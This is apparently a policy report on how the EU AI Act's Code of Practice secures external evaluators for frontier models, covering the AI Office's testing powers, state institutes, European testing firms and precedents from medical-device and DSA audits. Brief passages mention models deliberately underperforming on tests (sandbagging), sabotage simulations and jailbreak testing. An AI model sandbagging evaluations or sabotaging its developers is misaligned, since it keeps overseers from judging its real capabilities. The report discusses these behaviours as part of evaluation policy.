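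If the AI Office concluded that the search was inadequate, the exemption would not apply and the signatory would have failed to follow Appendix 3.5. The Commission probably could not fine the signatory for this alone, but the signatory would risk losing the "presumption of conformity" that CSET describes as a strong incentive to sign. If the signatory could not otherwise show that its testing met Article 55, the Commission could order changes or impose a fine. The Commission could also test the model itself.

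Smaller measures might be more useful for a first offence. The AI Office could ask the company to appoint an evaluator after the release and update its Model Report. It could also refuse to let the company submit its next report late, since late submission depends on good faith.

All of these steps would normally come after the model was on the market, so the AI Office has good reason to clarify the rule in advance. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that providers had won "important concessions" and that the credibility of Europe's AI framework now depended on robust oversight by the AI Office, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

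The office can issue guidance without amending the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code together with the office's guidance on the Act. It could specify how long before a release a search must begin, require companies to contact known evaluators directly, and make them justify leaving any risk without outside testing. It could also state that a company cannot claim the exemption after offering evaluators terms that conflict with the Code. Guidance would make it easier to tell whether a company faced a shortage of evaluators or did not look for them, but it would not create more evaluators.

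## Can public bodies do the testing instead?

Public bodies already do some of the testing, but they probably cannot take it over. The state institutes in the UK and the US test frontier models before release, and their tests can arguably count as external evaluation under the Code. However, they choose which models to test and answer to governments outside the EU. The AI Office has stronger legal powers to examine a model, but it acts as a regulator and normally only after the model is on the market. It also buys expertise from some of the organisations that test models for AI companies.

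### What the state institutes can offer

UK AISI is part of a British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's drafting chairs urged the Commission to learn from how UK AISI hires. UK AISI has its own headhunters, who have travelled to California to meet candidates. It pays technical staff much more than government jobs usually do, and it has sped up its recruitment. The chairs credit these methods with attracting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

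They also noted that the institute has no regulation to enforce. It therefore seems to depend on companies' consent and cannot require them to share a model.

UK AISI buys some of its expertise from outside. It spent £400,000 on a set of automated benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, according to its contract notice. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records another contract, for outside help with testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and act on their own. When a government hires a private testing firm, it takes up capacity that a provider could otherwise have used.

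CAISI, an institute within the US Department of Commerce, also relies on outside specialists. SecureBio (2026) describes an earlier CAISI contract for biological threat evaluations as its first major government award of this kind. SecureBio and CAISI both tested GPT-5 for biological risks, and they may have used some of the same methods or even the same tests. If so, there is less independent evidence on biological risks than the number of named testers suggests.

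France is the only EU member state with its own seat in the international network of institutes. In 2025 it launched INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA has no legal personality and coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It has access to good technical staff through these bodies, but developers do not name it in their disclosures as a tester of their models.

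### Would their tests count under the Code?

Neither the Code's glossary nor Appendix 3.5 mentions state institutes. The institutes easily meet the glossary's independence test because AI companies do not fund or manage them. The glossary also requires an evaluator to be a "natural or legal person". UK AISI is a unit of a ministry and INESIA is a network, but the state behind each is a legal person, so this requirement is unlikely to be an obstacle.

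Measure 1.1 of the Code is less clear. It asks signatories to describe how input from outsiders, "including governments", affects their decisions to release a model, other than through independent external evaluations. The drafters probably wanted to cover informal advice as well as test results, with government bodies able to provide either, though they may have thought of government input as separate from external evaluations.

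If so, a test by UK AISI or CAISI can count, but only if it meets the standards of Appendix 3. The evaluator needs adequate access and time, and the methods must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce the result. The provider also needs to know enough about the test to use the result in its risk assessment and describe it in its Model Report, which may be difficult when an institute keeps its methods secret.

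A provider can ask a government institute to test its model but cannot require it to. Still, a provider that never asked one would have a weak claim to the exemption for providers that cannot find an evaluator, especially for chemical risks, where the institutes are the only named testers.

The AI Office has not clearly settled how it would treat the institutes. The European Commission said its July 2026 workshop was about the standards evaluators should meet "when engaged by GPAI model providers". A state institute that tests a model under its own public mandate does not fit this description well. The office could settle this by stating in its guidance whether it accepts such tests and whether its proposed scoring system applies to them.

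### What if the EU relies on foreign governments?

UK AISI's work costs the EU nothing, and its testers are among the most experienced in the world. The EU has no obvious private alternative for testing chemical and nuclear risks. The AI Office would have little reason to reject good evidence just because a foreign government produced it.

The main problem is still the EU's lack of influence over these bodies. For example, the AI Office could not require an institute to finish a test by a European deadline.

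Secrecy could also prevent the AI Office from checking the results. Suppose CAISI found that a model gave useful help with designing a nuclear weapon. It might tell the company how to fix the problem but classify the details. The company could then disclose little more in its Model Report than that a test took place and that it responded, so the AI Office would have to trust both CAISI and the company.

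Tension between Brussels and Washington makes it riskier to depend on the American institute. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act. An administration that takes this view might not want a US agency to produce evidence that the EU could use against a US company. CAISI could quietly stop testing for risks that matter mainly to European regulators.

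State institutes are also less useful to some providers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the AI Office's first information requests also went to Chinese companies. A Chinese developer is unlikely to let an American or British government body examine an unreleased model, so it would need a private evaluator or a public one it trusted.

### When can the AI Office test a model itself?

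Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or have independent experts do so. It must first consult the AI Board. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, it can use the power on either of two grounds:

- It wants to check whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it has already requested is insufficient.
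- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

The office does not have to wait for an alert, which is only one example of what can prompt it to act. Before it demands access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the model's internal testing and safeguards. A formal request for access must give its legal basis and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing.

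To check compliance, the AI Office therefore has to ask questions before it can test. It began with the safety requests of August 2026 described earlier, which also covered how providers monitor their models after release. According to Mondaq, it sent separate questions about copyright and training data summaries to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or taken part in its informal talks. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

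Arab48 reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to the requests about training data, so far fewer companies may have had to explain their use of outside evaluators. That would fit the small number of providers of frontier models.

These requests for information could lead to testing. If a provider claimed to have searched for a biology evaluator but could not show whom it had contacted, the AI Office could treat the information as insufficient and consult the Board about evaluating the model.

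### What the implementing regulation adds

Article 92 of the AI Act mentions access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), published in draft in March 2026 and adopted on 20 July, gives more detail. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (its learned parameters), access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

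The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. A provider that could see the Commission's questions might adjust the model to do well on them.

The Commission's level of access is far greater than private evaluators usually receive. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gives METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as an example of limited access. METR reported that it had limited information about the model and that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging". Testers with the Commission's access could look for such deliberate underperformance in the model's internal reasoning, although reliable methods for doing so are still developing.

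Under the regulation, the Commission may also take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests an infringement at first sight.

The rules do not set a minimum length for an evaluation. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, had asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, and for the right to extend them. The Commission can still allow enough time in each case, but no rule guarantees this to the people it appoints.

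### How independent must the Commission's experts be?

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests, keep information secure and stay independent during the appointment. A provider may object to the appointment, giving reasons, and the Commission may end it if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

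Uuk thought the draft's version of these rules was weaker than the rules for medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency, for example, restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He pointed out that the draft did not require AI experts to declare conflicts of interest. The final regulation does require this.

But he also argued that strict rules on past work would be impractical for now, because the pool of qualified candidates "remains very limited". He proposed no restrictions based on past jobs until August 2028, so people could come straight from AI companies if they had cut their current ties. Stricter rules would apply after that. He also wanted to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment.

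The final regulation includes neither the transition period nor the bar on later employment. The Commission weighs each expert's past ties case by case. This makes it easier to hire people with recent industry experience, but it gives providers more room to object. It also does little to stop experts from softening their findings in the hope of a job.

### Who would do the work?

The European Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel to an evaluation directly, without the call for applications that it normally needs. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve two-year terms and advise on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, among other subjects.

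The panel is probably better at choosing and judging tests than at running them, because its members are individual experts rather than a team with shared software, secure computers and experience of testing models together. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times. Mätzler describes the role as supporting model testing and evaluation.

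Running the tests takes more staff. The Code's chairs endorsed a call by a group of AI experts to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They said the office had few staff, though exceptional ones, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025) posted in November that the office planned to add more than 50 staff.

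The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), published in July, lists about 40 more openings expected on the enforcement team during 2027, subject to the EU's budget talks. The jobs are for contract agents, who are temporary staff on the EU's fixed pay scales. Forty people would be a fifth of the 200 the chairs wanted, and some would presumably handle documents and legal work. The Commission may also delay or cancel the recruitment. The chairs had warned that its usual approach to hiring would send much of the available talent to places like UK AISI instead.

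### The AI Office's contractors

The AI Office has also issued a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, worth €9.08 million in six lots according to the EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post aimed at possible bidders, gives values for the lots on the four specified risks. They total €6.8 million, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two lots.

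| Lot | Subject | Value | Contractors named in their own announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | None |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Part of the remaining €2.3 million | Technopolis Group |
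| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | Part of the remaining €2.3 million | None |

Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractors for the risk lots are to hold workshops on how each risk might arise, set thresholds and build tests that only the Commission will see. They will also brief the office regularly on new models and incidents, which partly meets the chairs' concern that nobody there follows frontier AI. The office can call on the contractors as needed for more complex work, such as red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people.

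FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) gives a three-year term for the first lot, which works out to €600,000 a year between six organisations. That would pay for one or two researchers at METR's advertised salaries, before any spending on laboratories or computing. The money can support a useful set of tests, but not regular hands-on evaluations of every provider's models.

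The winners also show how hard it is for the EU to avoid foreign expertise. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American non-profits, and GovAI, one of the subcontractors, is British. SaferAI is French. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy with offices in several European countries, had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code.

### Why enforcement testing can't replace the providers' testing

Providers need outside tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The AI Office's evaluations would usually come too late for that. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines to exclude models in research or development before they reach the market. The Commission's power to order interim measures suggests that it can act around the time of a launch, but that power is meant for emergencies.

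Even after release, the process could take months. On 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing replies to the requests it had sent seven weeks earlier, in August. Test results would arrive 16 weeks after release if the AI Office took three weeks to read a Model Report, seven to obtain and review more information, two to consult the Board and arrange access, and four to test the model. OpenAI has recently released a major model at least every 19 weeks on average, so it might be about to replace the model by then.

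The AI Office also needs a legal reason for each evaluation. A provider that has found no evaluator cannot use Article 92 to order a test.

Testing by the AI Office could also blur who is responsible for a model's safety. Outside evaluations are part of the provider's case that the risk is acceptable. If the office produced that evidence and the model later caused harm, the office would have to judge a provider's decision that relied on its own tests. The provider could argue that the office had already found the model safe.

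Doing all the testing would also take up most of the office's staff. The middle case described earlier, with ten providers and short assessments, needs about 29 person-years a year, or nearly three-quarters of the 40 new posts. With long assessments, it would need 160 person-years, or four-fifths of the 200 people that the chairs wanted for the whole Act.

The AI Office would probably get more from its powers by checking a few models closely. It could run its private tests on a model and compare the results with the provider's Model Report. If the provider's evaluators had missed something important, the office could question the provider's other reports too. A few checks might make every provider more careful about which evaluators it chose. This depends on the office being willing to use its powers, and a Commission official told Soares that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue"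 with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which was among the groups calling for early use of the powers, said the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

Even a few checks would draw on the same specialists that AI companies use. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI in 2026 while also working for the AI Office on biological risks. If the office wanted to evaluate Astra in early 2027, SecureBio would be a natural choice, but the Commission would have to take SecureBio's work for OpenAI into account, and another expert might have to check its findings. The same problem would arise with METR and Apollo on loss of control, because both have been working with OpenAI.

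The Commission could avoid such conflicts, and get more reliable evidence, by paying some evaluators to work only for it. But those evaluators would no longer be available to providers. Unless the Commission also paid to train new ones, a provider could more easily show that it had found nobody to test its model.

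## Are European assessment firms emerging?

Several European firms now test AI models or advise on their risks, but most of their published work concerns products that businesses build with AI. SaferAI, based in Paris, probably comes closest to what the Code requires, because it studies how AI could make serious attacks more likely or more damaging. Giskard, also French, has the most relevant experience of testing models directly. In the published work described below, no firm tests whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control.

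According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and some of this expertise is urgently needed within it.

### Why testing products is different from testing for dangerous capabilities

Europe has a large industry that checks whether machines and medical devices conform to set requirements, and parts of it are moving into AI. Nemko Digital, the AI arm of a Norwegian testing group, offers in a marketing article, *EU Strengthens AI Act Enforcement With Independent Expert Support* (2026), to turn the Act's duties into compliance plans and prepare companies for certification. In a conformity check, the assessor knows beforehand what the product is for and what requirements it must meet. Under the AI Act, for example, the maker of software that sorts job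 applications must document the system, let a person oversee it and make it accurate enough for its purpose.

A test for dangerous capabilities has no such list of requirements. The evaluator has to work out what a determined person could do with the model, and then try hard to make the model do it. If the model fails, either it lacks the ability or the evaluator gave it poor instructions and tools. An evaluator without expertise in the risk can't tell which, so a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe. The Commission also treats the two activities as separate. It plans to support a European body for evaluating models from 2027, and has specified that this body will not be a conformity assessment body.

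Adversarial testing of language models is closer to what the Code requires. Testers write prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) and count how often they succeed. Suppose a firm asks a model 500 times for help growing a pathogen and gets an answer 50 times. The provider should know that the safeguards failed in 10 percent of attempts. But only someone who knows the laboratory work can judge whether all 50 answers contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment, or whether one of them supplies a step that textbooks leave out.

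Testing for loss of control has less in common with jailbreaking, because the risk is that the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. Experience writing hostile prompts is of little help in building simulations like UK AISI's, which give a model the chance to sabotage its developers' work.

Adversarial testing counts as relevant experience. When the AI Office invited experts to its July 2026 workshop, the European Commission listed red teaming (another name for adversarial testing) among the qualifying types of evaluation, alongside studies of how much a model helps people and tests that examine its internal workings. Gray Swan's tests of GPT-5's biological safeguards were also adversarial. A European firm could build on adversarial testing too, but it would need to cover the specified risks as well as general bad behaviour.

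### Giskard

Giskard sells software that tests AI assistants for security problems and invented answers, mainly to the companies that build or use them. Its best-known research is Phare, a public benchmark for comparing language models. *Phare* (2025) covers three problems:

- hallucination, where a model makes things up;
- stereotypes in what it writes;
- harmful answers.

The tests are in English, French and Spanish. Leading models consistently struggled with hallucination, and their reliability varied a lot with the context.

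The paper acknowledges the benchmark's limits. Most tests consist of a single question and answer, so they provide little evidence of how a model performs when it works on a task for hours. Another AI model grades the answers, which can introduce bias. Tests for CBRN risks and jailbreaks were still only planned.

Giskard added the jailbreak tests in December 2025, along with models that reason at length before answering. According to its *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), better reasoning did not necessarily make a model more secure. Giskard sells security testing and did this analysis itself, but if the finding is right, a provider cannot assume that a more capable flagship model will resist attacks better, and would have to test the new model's safeguards again.

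Phare is good evidence that Giskard has the technical skill to test models at scale. The Code's first condition also requires expertise in the particular risk, and Phare is weak evidence of that because its tests for stereotypes and false claims have little to do with biology or sabotage. Giskard publishes a security policy and runs a trust centre where customers can look up how it protects data. This is a reasonable start for work through a provider's ordinary interface, but it does not show that the company could protect the details of an unreleased frontier model from a well-funded attacker.

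### LatticeFlow AI

LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company, helps organisations turn rules about AI into technical tests. It reportedly worked with the university ETH Zurich on COMPL-AI, which applies this method to the AI Act. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act's legal requirements into measurable properties of language models and collects existing benchmarks for those properties. The first version had about 27 benchmarks. Its developers ran them on 12 leading models and found that none fully met the requirements, according to a survey, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).

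This result is weak evidence about systemic risk. A model could fail because it treats groups of people unequally, even if it would be useless to a terrorist, and a dangerous model could do well on every benchmark. COMPL-AI came out nine months before the Code, which lists four specified risks. The survey's summary of the framework lists no technical requirement for human agency, the principle that seems closest to loss of control. COMPL-AI's developers acknowledged choosing breadth over depth, with only a few benchmarks for each requirement.

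LatticeFlow AI's *The US and EU Agree* (June 2026) argues that frontier developers should not be the only ones to assess their models, but says that businesses already using AI assistants and decision tools face a more immediate challenge. The company probably expects to find its customers among these businesses. Few providers need evaluators under the Code, whereas many thousands of European companies use AI. Soder and Oueslati point out that Europe's strength is likely to lie in applying AI across its industries, not in building the largest models. A European start-up that wants steady income therefore has good reason to test AI products rather than frontier models.

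### SaferAI

SaferAI specialises in risk modelling, which estimates how much harm a given ability could cause. It has worked for two governments, and it belongs to the consortium that FAR.AI leads on CBRN risk for the AI Office. SaferAI, the European member, contributes AI governance and risk modelling, while the deepest knowledge of biology comes from SecureBio, an American partner that assesses biological threats. A subcontractor, Nemesys Insights, brings knowledge of all four kinds of weapon.

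The British government has also hired SaferAI to review how UK AISI assesses risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the award notice, records that DSIT received one tender and awarded the contract directly, on the grounds that competition was absent for technical reasons. This suggests that DSIT rated SaferAI's expertise highly, though it may also reflect how few organisations do this work.

Two papers from December 2025, which appear to come from SaferAI's research team, explain the method. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide cyber risk into typical kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how often an attack succeeds, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first make these estimates for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each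 estimate would change if attackers had a model with a certain benchmark score.

In a simplified example with invented figures, ten criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim €1 million. The expected damage is 10 × 20 × 0.05 × €1 million = €10 million a year. If a new model lets each group attempt 30 attacks and raises the success rate to 8 percent, these two modest-looking changes together more than double the expected damage, to 10 × 30 × 0.08 × €1 million = €24 million a year.

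The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), suggests using such models to set risk thresholds and to decide which tests and safeguards deserve the most effort. This could help signatories set their capability tiers. The estimates still depend on expert judgement, and small errors in each of four quantities can add up to a large one.

A risk model also needs test results from someone else. If an evaluator underestimated what an AI model could do, SaferAI's calculation would underestimate the harm. SaferAI could therefore help a signatory interpret external evaluations, but its published work does not show that it could run them alone.

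SaferAI's work for the AI Office could also make it harder for providers to hire SaferAI. A provider that did so might learn, even by accident, about the private tests that contractors build for the European Commission. The AI Office would probably want SaferAI to use separate staff for the two jobs, which is difficult for a small organisation, even though this risk would not make SaferAI dependent on the provider under the Code's definition.

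### Other firms and universities

Another start-up, CalypsoAI, shows why "AI security" can be a misleading label. It was based in Ireland and had raised more than $38 million when it began to rank popular models in February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard for AI models* (2025). An AI agent carried out simulated attacks on each model. CalypsoAI says the score measures how easily common attacks manipulate a model into harmful or forbidden output. The Code's cyber risk is mainly about what attackers could do with a model's help. A model could rank first for resisting manipulation and still give anyone with legitimate access a great deal of help with hacking.

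White Circle, in Paris, makes software that checks the inputs and outputs of a company's AI models against that company's policies. Its backers include OpenAI's head of developer experience and an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). White Circle does not present itself as an evaluator of frontier models. If it became one, the AI Office would want to know how large those stakes were, although personal investments by two employees would not necessarily make it dependent on OpenAI or Anthropic.

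European universities mostly appear as advisers so far. The Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks for the AI Office until the end of 2028, with academics from Leiden and Oxford and partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The team will build risk models and run evaluations when the office requests them. These risks are not among the four specified ones, but the methods could help in studying manipulation. The Commission's research centre also published an outside study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025). Work like this could help individual researchers show expertise, though their groups would still struggle to test a model at short notice.

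### How close are they to qualifying?

The table compares the three organisations profiled above against the Code's first two conditions. Any of them could meet the third by signing an agreement to protect confidential information.

| Organisation | Expertise shown in published work | Evidence on information security | Work it could most plausibly do for a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard (France) | Large-scale testing of language models, including jailbreaks | Public security policy and trust centre | Testing safeguards, with specialists in the risk |
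| LatticeFlow AI (Switzerland) | Choosing and running benchmarks against legal requirements | None described above | Automated tests, with specialists in the risk |
| SaferAI (France) | Modelling of cyber risk, and CBRN risk modelling for the AI Office | Contracts with two public authorities, which may have checked its security | Interpreting results as part of a larger team |

None of the three covers a specified risk alone, but each could do so in partnership, as the CBRN consortium already does for the AI Office. For example, a signatory might hire Giskard to attack its safeguards and a university's virologists to judge the model's answers. The partners would need time to learn to work together, and the signatory would have to be confident that both could keep its information secure.

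European evaluators could probably appear soonest in cyber offence. The Commission thinks Europe could lead in evaluating models for cybersecurity because it already has excellent specialists. Loss of control looks hardest, because none of the organisations described here has published tests for it.

### Does it matter where an evaluator is based?

Security clearance is the best reason to want evaluators inside the EU, but its value depends more on the member state than on the EU. France is the only member state with nuclear weapons, so a French evaluator with cleared staff could probably judge a model's nuclear knowledge better than one from Ireland or Latvia. A London-based evaluator with British clearance might do the work just as well, but it would not count as European for this argument because the British government would decide what it could tell the AI Office.

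Trade secrets matter more to some providers than others. Mistral might not want to show an unreleased model to an American evaluator if it worried that an American court or agency could demand the evaluator's records. An evaluator in Paris would avoid that problem. A British evaluator would only partly avoid it. American agencies usually couldn't reach its records, but Mistral would still be trusting a foreign legal system. American providers have less reason to want a European evaluator, and some might worry that it would be too close to the regulator.

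The Commission worries most about depending on foreign governments. Its action plan describes access to frontier cyber capabilities as a matter of "technological sovereignty" and calls for contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority withdraws access to a model. A similar decision could deprive the EU of an evaluator, even one based in London, since the EU cannot instruct the British government. A private firm such as Apollo is less exposed to this risk than UK AISI, because ministers do not decide what it works on.

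However, a European evaluator would only partly remove this dependence. Most frontier models come from American companies, so the evaluator would still need an American company's permission to test them. If the US government told developers not to share unreleased models with foreigners, an evaluator in Paris could lose access that one in Berkeley would keep.

Being close to the AI Office is useful for meetings and for hiring staff who know how it works. London should count as European here, because it is about two hours from Brussels by train and British experts already work on the office's contracts. But the office does not need an evaluator nearby to see its results, because signatories must submit any available reports from external evaluators with their Model Reports.

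Being near the provider matters more when evaluators are embedded in the company. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Most of these teams would presumably have to work in California. Martino Lena also argues that access is not enough, because providers still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. An evaluator that accepted a provider's definitions would have this problem wherever it was based.

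Language may be a better practical reason to want local evaluators, at least for testing manipulation. The EU has 24 official languages, and Phare, a European benchmark, covers only three. A study of how well a model persuades English speakers might not show how it would affect Polish or Greek voters. A Polish or Greek evaluator would find it easier to recruit participants and would know which political claims people there already believe. London-based evaluators have no particular advantage over American ones here.

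However, the Code sets no nationality requirement, and the AI Office has not applied one to its own contractors. A company's ownership can also change quickly. The American firm F5 announced in September 2025 that it would buy CalypsoAI, seven months after the Irish start-up launched its ranking.

The strongest objection to preferring EU evaluators is that there are too few of them. If the AI Office accepted only evaluators based in the EU, none of the nine organisations that have publicly tested frontier models for the specified risks would qualify. Signatories could then search for a qualified evaluator, find none and claim the exemption for one risk after another. More models would go without outside testing as a result of a rule meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign testers.

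## What would enlarge the supply of evaluators?

The EU has previously made companies use independent assessors when few organisations were ready for the work, under its 2017 regulation on medical devices and its 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. The medical device assessors could not keep up, and the EU postponed its deadlines by years. The audits of online platforms appeared on time, but critics found many of them shallow.

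### Medical devices: too few assessors and a later deadline

All but the simplest medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before a company can sell them in the EU. Notified bodies are testing and certification organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate. The 2017 regulation set stricter requirements for devices and for notified bodies, which had to apply for designation again.

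As many as 80 notified bodies were once active under the EU's main older medical device law, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. RAPS reported in early 2020 that 49 remained and that 44 had applied for designation under the new regulation, which began to apply in May 2021. Medilink Midlands reported that the authorities had designated only 30 by June 2022. Designation took 842 days on average, or more than two years, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

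The 30 notified bodies already managed about 80 percent of the existing certificates, so their number was only part of the problem. They also issued new certificates too slowly. Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace certificates from the old system. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace, notified bodies would have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, but more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. The European Commission partly blamed the manufacturers, many of which had not prepared for the stricter rules.

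Team-NB (2023), an association of notified bodies, wrote that it was already clear by the end of 2021 that nobody could recertify every medical device in time. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline for most of these devices, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the others (Clinical Researcher, 2023).

Setting a strict bar without enough assessors thus delayed the rule itself. A similar delay would do more damage in AI. A pacemaker certified under the old rules has at least passed an earlier check and stays the same device for years, whereas a new AI model has no earlier certificate. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about ten major models during a three-and-a-half-year suspension of outside testing. The Code's no-evaluator exemption is a better way to handle a shortage because it applies to one provider and one model at a time and leaves the rule in force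 for everyone else.

### Online platforms: quick audits by large accounting firms

The DSA requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The first audit period ran from August 2023 to August 2024, according to Holistic AI's *The conclusion of the first independent DSA audit period*. By December 2024, auditors had assessed 19 services against 178 obligations and the services had published the results, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The full set of audits was therefore public about 15 months after the first audit period began.

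The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EY alone did about half. For the other two audits, X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a small AI specialist. Many of the firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press.

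The accounting firms had staff, established independence procedures and a general standard for assurance work called ISAE 3000. Under this standard, auditors mainly inspect records, watch procedures, interview staff and repeat some checks themselves. These methods suit accounts and IT controls, which change slowly, but Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Checkbox* that they don't suit algorithms that change constantly. They compared four audit reports and found that auditors had tested the same legal duties in quite different ways. The platforms may not target minors with advertising based on profiling when they know "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Facebook's auditors treated the age users gave as enough to establish reasonable certainty.

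Other researchers found similar weaknesses. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating the company. EY had also agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, so it often judged Facebook against Facebook's own definitions. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that most audits relied heavily on the platforms' documents and included little independent testing.

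X's experience illustrates the risk of letting companies choose their own auditors. After FTI Consulting gave X negative conclusions on its handling of systemic risks, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second year. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. Albert asks whether the platforms have already captured the audit system.

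The auditors did find faults, however. KPMG counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services in the first year. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11 to 6 percent in the second year. All three writers work for KPMG and see this as better compliance, but it could also mean that auditors became more lenient.

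The accounting firms entered this market quickly because they could reuse what they already knew. A firm like EY could probably check a provider's safety records within months, but it has no method for finding out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the AI Office accepted such firms as evaluators because of their size and reputation, they might win most of the work before specialists had time to grow.

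A partnership could avoid this. The DSA's audit rules allow several organisations to supply the required expertise jointly, as long as each one is independent, according to Zornetta. The AI Office could apply the same rule to evaluators under the Code. A large firm could then provide project managers and secure offices while SecureBio or a university laboratory did the testing.

### Accreditation or an official shortlist

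Under an accreditation scheme, an official body would vet evaluators in advance. Providers could then choose from a list, and would find it harder to claim that they had found no qualified evaluator.

The AI Office's Network of Evaluators could be a starting point. *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* (Bertuzzi, MLex, 2025) reported that the network might supply a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers for AI companies and the Commission to hire. At the time, the network had no formal role. Its members never had to prove their competence, so the AI Office would have to vet them before providers could rely on the list.

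Accreditation would probably help newcomers most. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell who can do the work. As a result, a large company that needs an AI evaluation tends to call one of a few well-known firms. With accreditation, a new group of virologists could win its first contract without already having a famous client.

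To accredit evaluators, the AI Office would need staff to examine each one's methods, security and finances, and small evaluators would have to spend time on applications. The main objection is that accreditation does not train anyone. It helps providers find people who are already competent, and a strict scheme could exclude some of them. If the AI Office opened a scheme in January 2027 and took as long over each evaluator as the authorities took over notified bodies, it would not accredit the first ones until April 2029.

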